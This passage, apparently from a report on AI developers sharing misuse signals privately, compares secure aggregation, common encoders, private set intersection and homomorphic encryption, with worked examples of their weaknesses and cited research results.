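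Storing numbers less precisely is simpler, but it comes with no guarantee. Seputis and colleagues tested 8-bit rounding and found that it cut Vec2Text's score for recovered phrases from 59 to 19 on a collection of debate arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on short questions from Quora. Short prompts may therefore remain fairly exposed even to an inverter not adapted to the rounding.

### Showing the coordinator only a total

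Secure aggregation hides each developer's mean from the coordinator. In a common version, each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, or mask, for every position. One of them adds it and the other subtracts it.

Suppose the first numbers in the means of developers A, B and C are 3, 5 and 2. A and B agree on the mask 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 9. A sends 3 + 7 + 4 = 14, B sends 5 − 7 + 9 = 7, and C sends 2 − 4 − 9 = −11. The coordinator adds these up and gets 10, which is the sum of 3, 5 and 2. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so a masked value on its own looks random.

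The masks must be new each time. If A's number rises to 6 the following week and A uses the same masks, it sends 17. The coordinator can subtract the previous week's 14 and learn that the number rose by 3. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues found this flaw in MicroSecAgg, a protocol that reuses masks to reduce communication (*Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, 2024). They recommend deriving each round's mask from a permanent secret and a changing value, such as the round number. The flaw would be serious for an exchange of means, because an attacker needs the change between releases to isolate a new conversation.

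Even a correct protocol reveals the total, and a dishonest coordinator may be able to shape what goes into it. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, demonstrated this in federated learning. Their malicious server sends each participant a slightly different model. It alters one layer so that the vector entering the last layer has a value chosen by the server, whatever the participant's data. Let eᵤ be the chosen vector for participant u. In the summed gradient, row i of the last layer is

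Σ gᵤᵢ eᵤ

where gᵤᵢ depends on the labels of participant u's data. The server knows every eᵤ, so it can solve for the gᵤᵢ. If the chosen vectors for two participants are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the sum is (0.3, −0.2), then the first participant's value is 0.3 and the second's is −0.2. From these values, the server works out how many examples of each class every participant has. The researchers recovered the labels with 100% accuracy on several image datasets.

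In a cruder earlier attack, the server sends a working model to one target and models that produce gradients of zero to everyone else, so the total is the target's gradient. A coordinator that distributes the encoder for an exchange of means could do the same thing by giving all but one developer an encoder that returns zeros. Developers can prevent this by checking that their copy is identical to the published one. But they cannot prevent all the other participants from pooling their means and subtracting them from the total to get the remaining developer's mean.

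Secure aggregation works well with differential privacy. If ten developers each have 100 conversations and release only the overall mean, they can add the smaller amount of noise needed for 1,000 conversations rather than the amount needed for 100. Facts about any one developer's batch also become harder to find, provided the developers publish nothing else about their batches. However, if the vectors are activations from each developer's own model, adding the means only makes sense if each position in one model's vector corresponds to the same position in the others'.

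The main drawback is that a total does not show whether two developers' means match. Ten unrelated means of length 1 have a total with a squared length of about 10. If two of them are identical, it rises to about 12. But if unrelated means typically have a cosine similarity of 0.1 in either direction, chance changes the squared length by about 1.3. Even a clear signal would not show which two developers match. The protocol is better suited to computing a common baseline from ordinary traffic, or to counting the conversations all the developers have seen from a campaign they have already identified.

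### Using a common encoder

If developers all use the same public encoder, their means are comparable and don't include activations from their own models. Fine-tuning a model can then affect the developer's mean only through the wording of the model's replies, and the developer can avoid this effect by encoding only the customers' messages.

The choice of conversations still reveals what the detector recognises. But the developer can keep using its own activations to flag misuse and run the public encoder only on the flagged conversations. Its detector is then as accurate as before. The developer may, however, lose the ability to match campaigns by features that its model represents and the encoder does not, such as the purpose behind an innocent-looking request. None of the experiments described so far measured this loss.

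The drawback is that every participant can run the encoder without noise, which makes both reconstruction and membership tests easier. Zhang and colleagues assume this access in their attack on noisy embeddings.

Adding noise limits what recipients can learn about individual conversations, and using a common encoder keeps facts about the source model out of the mean. With both protections, the mean still reveals a campaign's shared template.

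Participants could protect the template from outsiders by multiplying their vectors by a shared secret rotation. Rotation preserves the similarities between vectors, so a coordinator who didn't know the rotation could still compare the means. Someone with a leaked copy of the template could not run guesses through the encoder and compare the results with it directly. But participants would know the rotation, and anyone with enough texts and their rotated vectors could work it out.

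### Finding common items in private

Developers could look for some signs of misuse without sharing averages, by comparing lists of IP addresses, payment details or exact prompts. Exchanging ordinary hashes of these items would do little to protect IP addresses, since anyone can hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches. Developers could instead use private set intersection, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only which items appear on several lists.

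*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a version of private set intersection that reveals items held by at least t participants. It is designed for Canadian universities and research institutions that look for attackers together. Earlier work had found that treating an outside IP address as malicious if it contacts enough institutions within a certain time catches 95% of attacks on several institutions. But to apply this rule, the institutions were sending their complete network logs to a central organisation, CANARIE.

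The protocol uses the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Participants share a secret key. With a threshold of two, they use it to turn each address into the slope of a line that has height 0 at position 0. If an address has slope 5, participant 1 sends the line's height at position 1, which is 5, and participant 2 sends its height at position 2, which is 10. The line through these two points has height 0 at position 0, so the coordinator knows that the addresses match. If participant 2 has a different address, with slope 7, it sends 14. The line through the two points then has height −4 at position 0, so the addresses don't match. The coordinator can calculate a slope from a single point, but without the secret key it cannot tell which address the slope came from. With a threshold of three, the protocol uses parabolas.

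The coordinator also has to know which points to combine. Trying every combination would take far too long, so each participant places its points in a table of numbered slots, using the address and the key to determine the slot. If two of its addresses land in the same slot, the participant keeps only one. Each participant fills 20 tables with different arrangements, which reduces the chance of missing a given match to less than one in a trillion. Random numbers fill the empty slots.

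Arpaci and colleagues tested the protocol on a week of logs from 54 institutions, with a threshold of three and a new run for each hour. On average, 33 institutions took part in a run, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. Finding the matches took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most, on a server with 80 processor cores. The best earlier method would have taken days. Ten AI developers with lists of the same length would have far fewer combinations of participants, so if the time scales with that number, finding the matches would take about four seconds.

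The method protects the source model completely, because participants share nothing that comes from it. It also protects items that fall below the threshold, if participants follow the rules and the coordinator does not collude with them. A second version withstands some collusion, but data preparation takes about ten times as long. Neither version stops a participant from adding items it has never seen in order to find out whether others have them. With a threshold of two, a rival could test a guessed prompt against everyone's lists this way.

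Investigators may also need to know who else has seen an item. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) presents two protocols that identify which participants hold each match. With five participants, a threshold of three and lists of 16,384 items, the faster one ran about 15,000 times as fast as an earlier protocol with the same function. At that threshold, it is secure only if no participants collude. The other protocol protects an honest participant even if all the rest collude, but it was only about 500 times as fast as the earlier one. Identifying the holders helps developers contact each other but also reveals which of them a campaign has targeted.

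For detecting campaigns, the biggest limitation is that items have to be identical to match. If an attacker changes one word in a prompt, the new version no longer matches. A comparison of exact texts would miss most of the tens of thousands of variations on one prompt in Anthropic's example.

Developers could extend the method to near-copies by turning each vector into short codes, somewhat as BinaryShield does with the signs of embeddings. For example, they could record which side of 640 random planes a vector lies on, divide the results into 20 groups of 32, and enter each group as an item. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 would share at least one group about 92% of the time, but at a similarity of 0.8 the chance drops to about 1.3%. Using more, shorter groups would find more of these looser matches but also produce more false ones. This method is also hard to combine with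 noise. With the differential privacy settings above, adding noise to two identical means of 1,000 conversations would reduce their similarity to about 0.35, so they would practically never match.

### Calculating with encrypted data

A more flexible approach is homomorphic encryption, which allows encrypted numbers to be added and multiplied without decrypting them. In *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*, Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022) used it to let organisations analyse security incidents together. Each organisation keeps its records in its own copy of MISP, a widely used program for sharing threat information. It encrypts its contribution with a key that all participants created jointly, so no single organisation can decrypt another's data. The system decrypts only the final result, for the person who asked for it. The design protects an organisation's inputs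 even if all the others collude, provided that everyone follows the protocol.

The researchers used artificial data to count incidents by malware type across organisations, and found that encryption added negligible delay. They also trained a simple model to predict incidents' severity, using about a million public MISP records with 39 features each. It was right 96% of the time, and encryption did not reduce its accuracy. However, several of the most useful features described the record itself, such as whether an analyst had finished examining the incident. The test is therefore better evidence that encrypted training works than that the model would help catch new attacks.

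These calculations need organisations to describe incidents in the same way. If one records a piece of malware as "Emotet" and another uses a different name, the encrypted total counts them separately. Comparing mean vectors would avoid this limit because an inner product needs only multiplication and addition, but Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues did not test this.

Encryption would keep the means secret during the calculation, but the results could still reveal them. Suppose a participant can submit any vector and receive its exact inner product with a rival's mean. Submitting a vector with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else gives it the mean's first number, and repeating this for each of the 4,096 positions gives it the whole mean. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests, adding noise to the results, or reporting only whether the similarity exceeds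 a threshold. Even with a threshold, a participant could submit the vector of a guessed template and learn whether the rival had flagged something similar.
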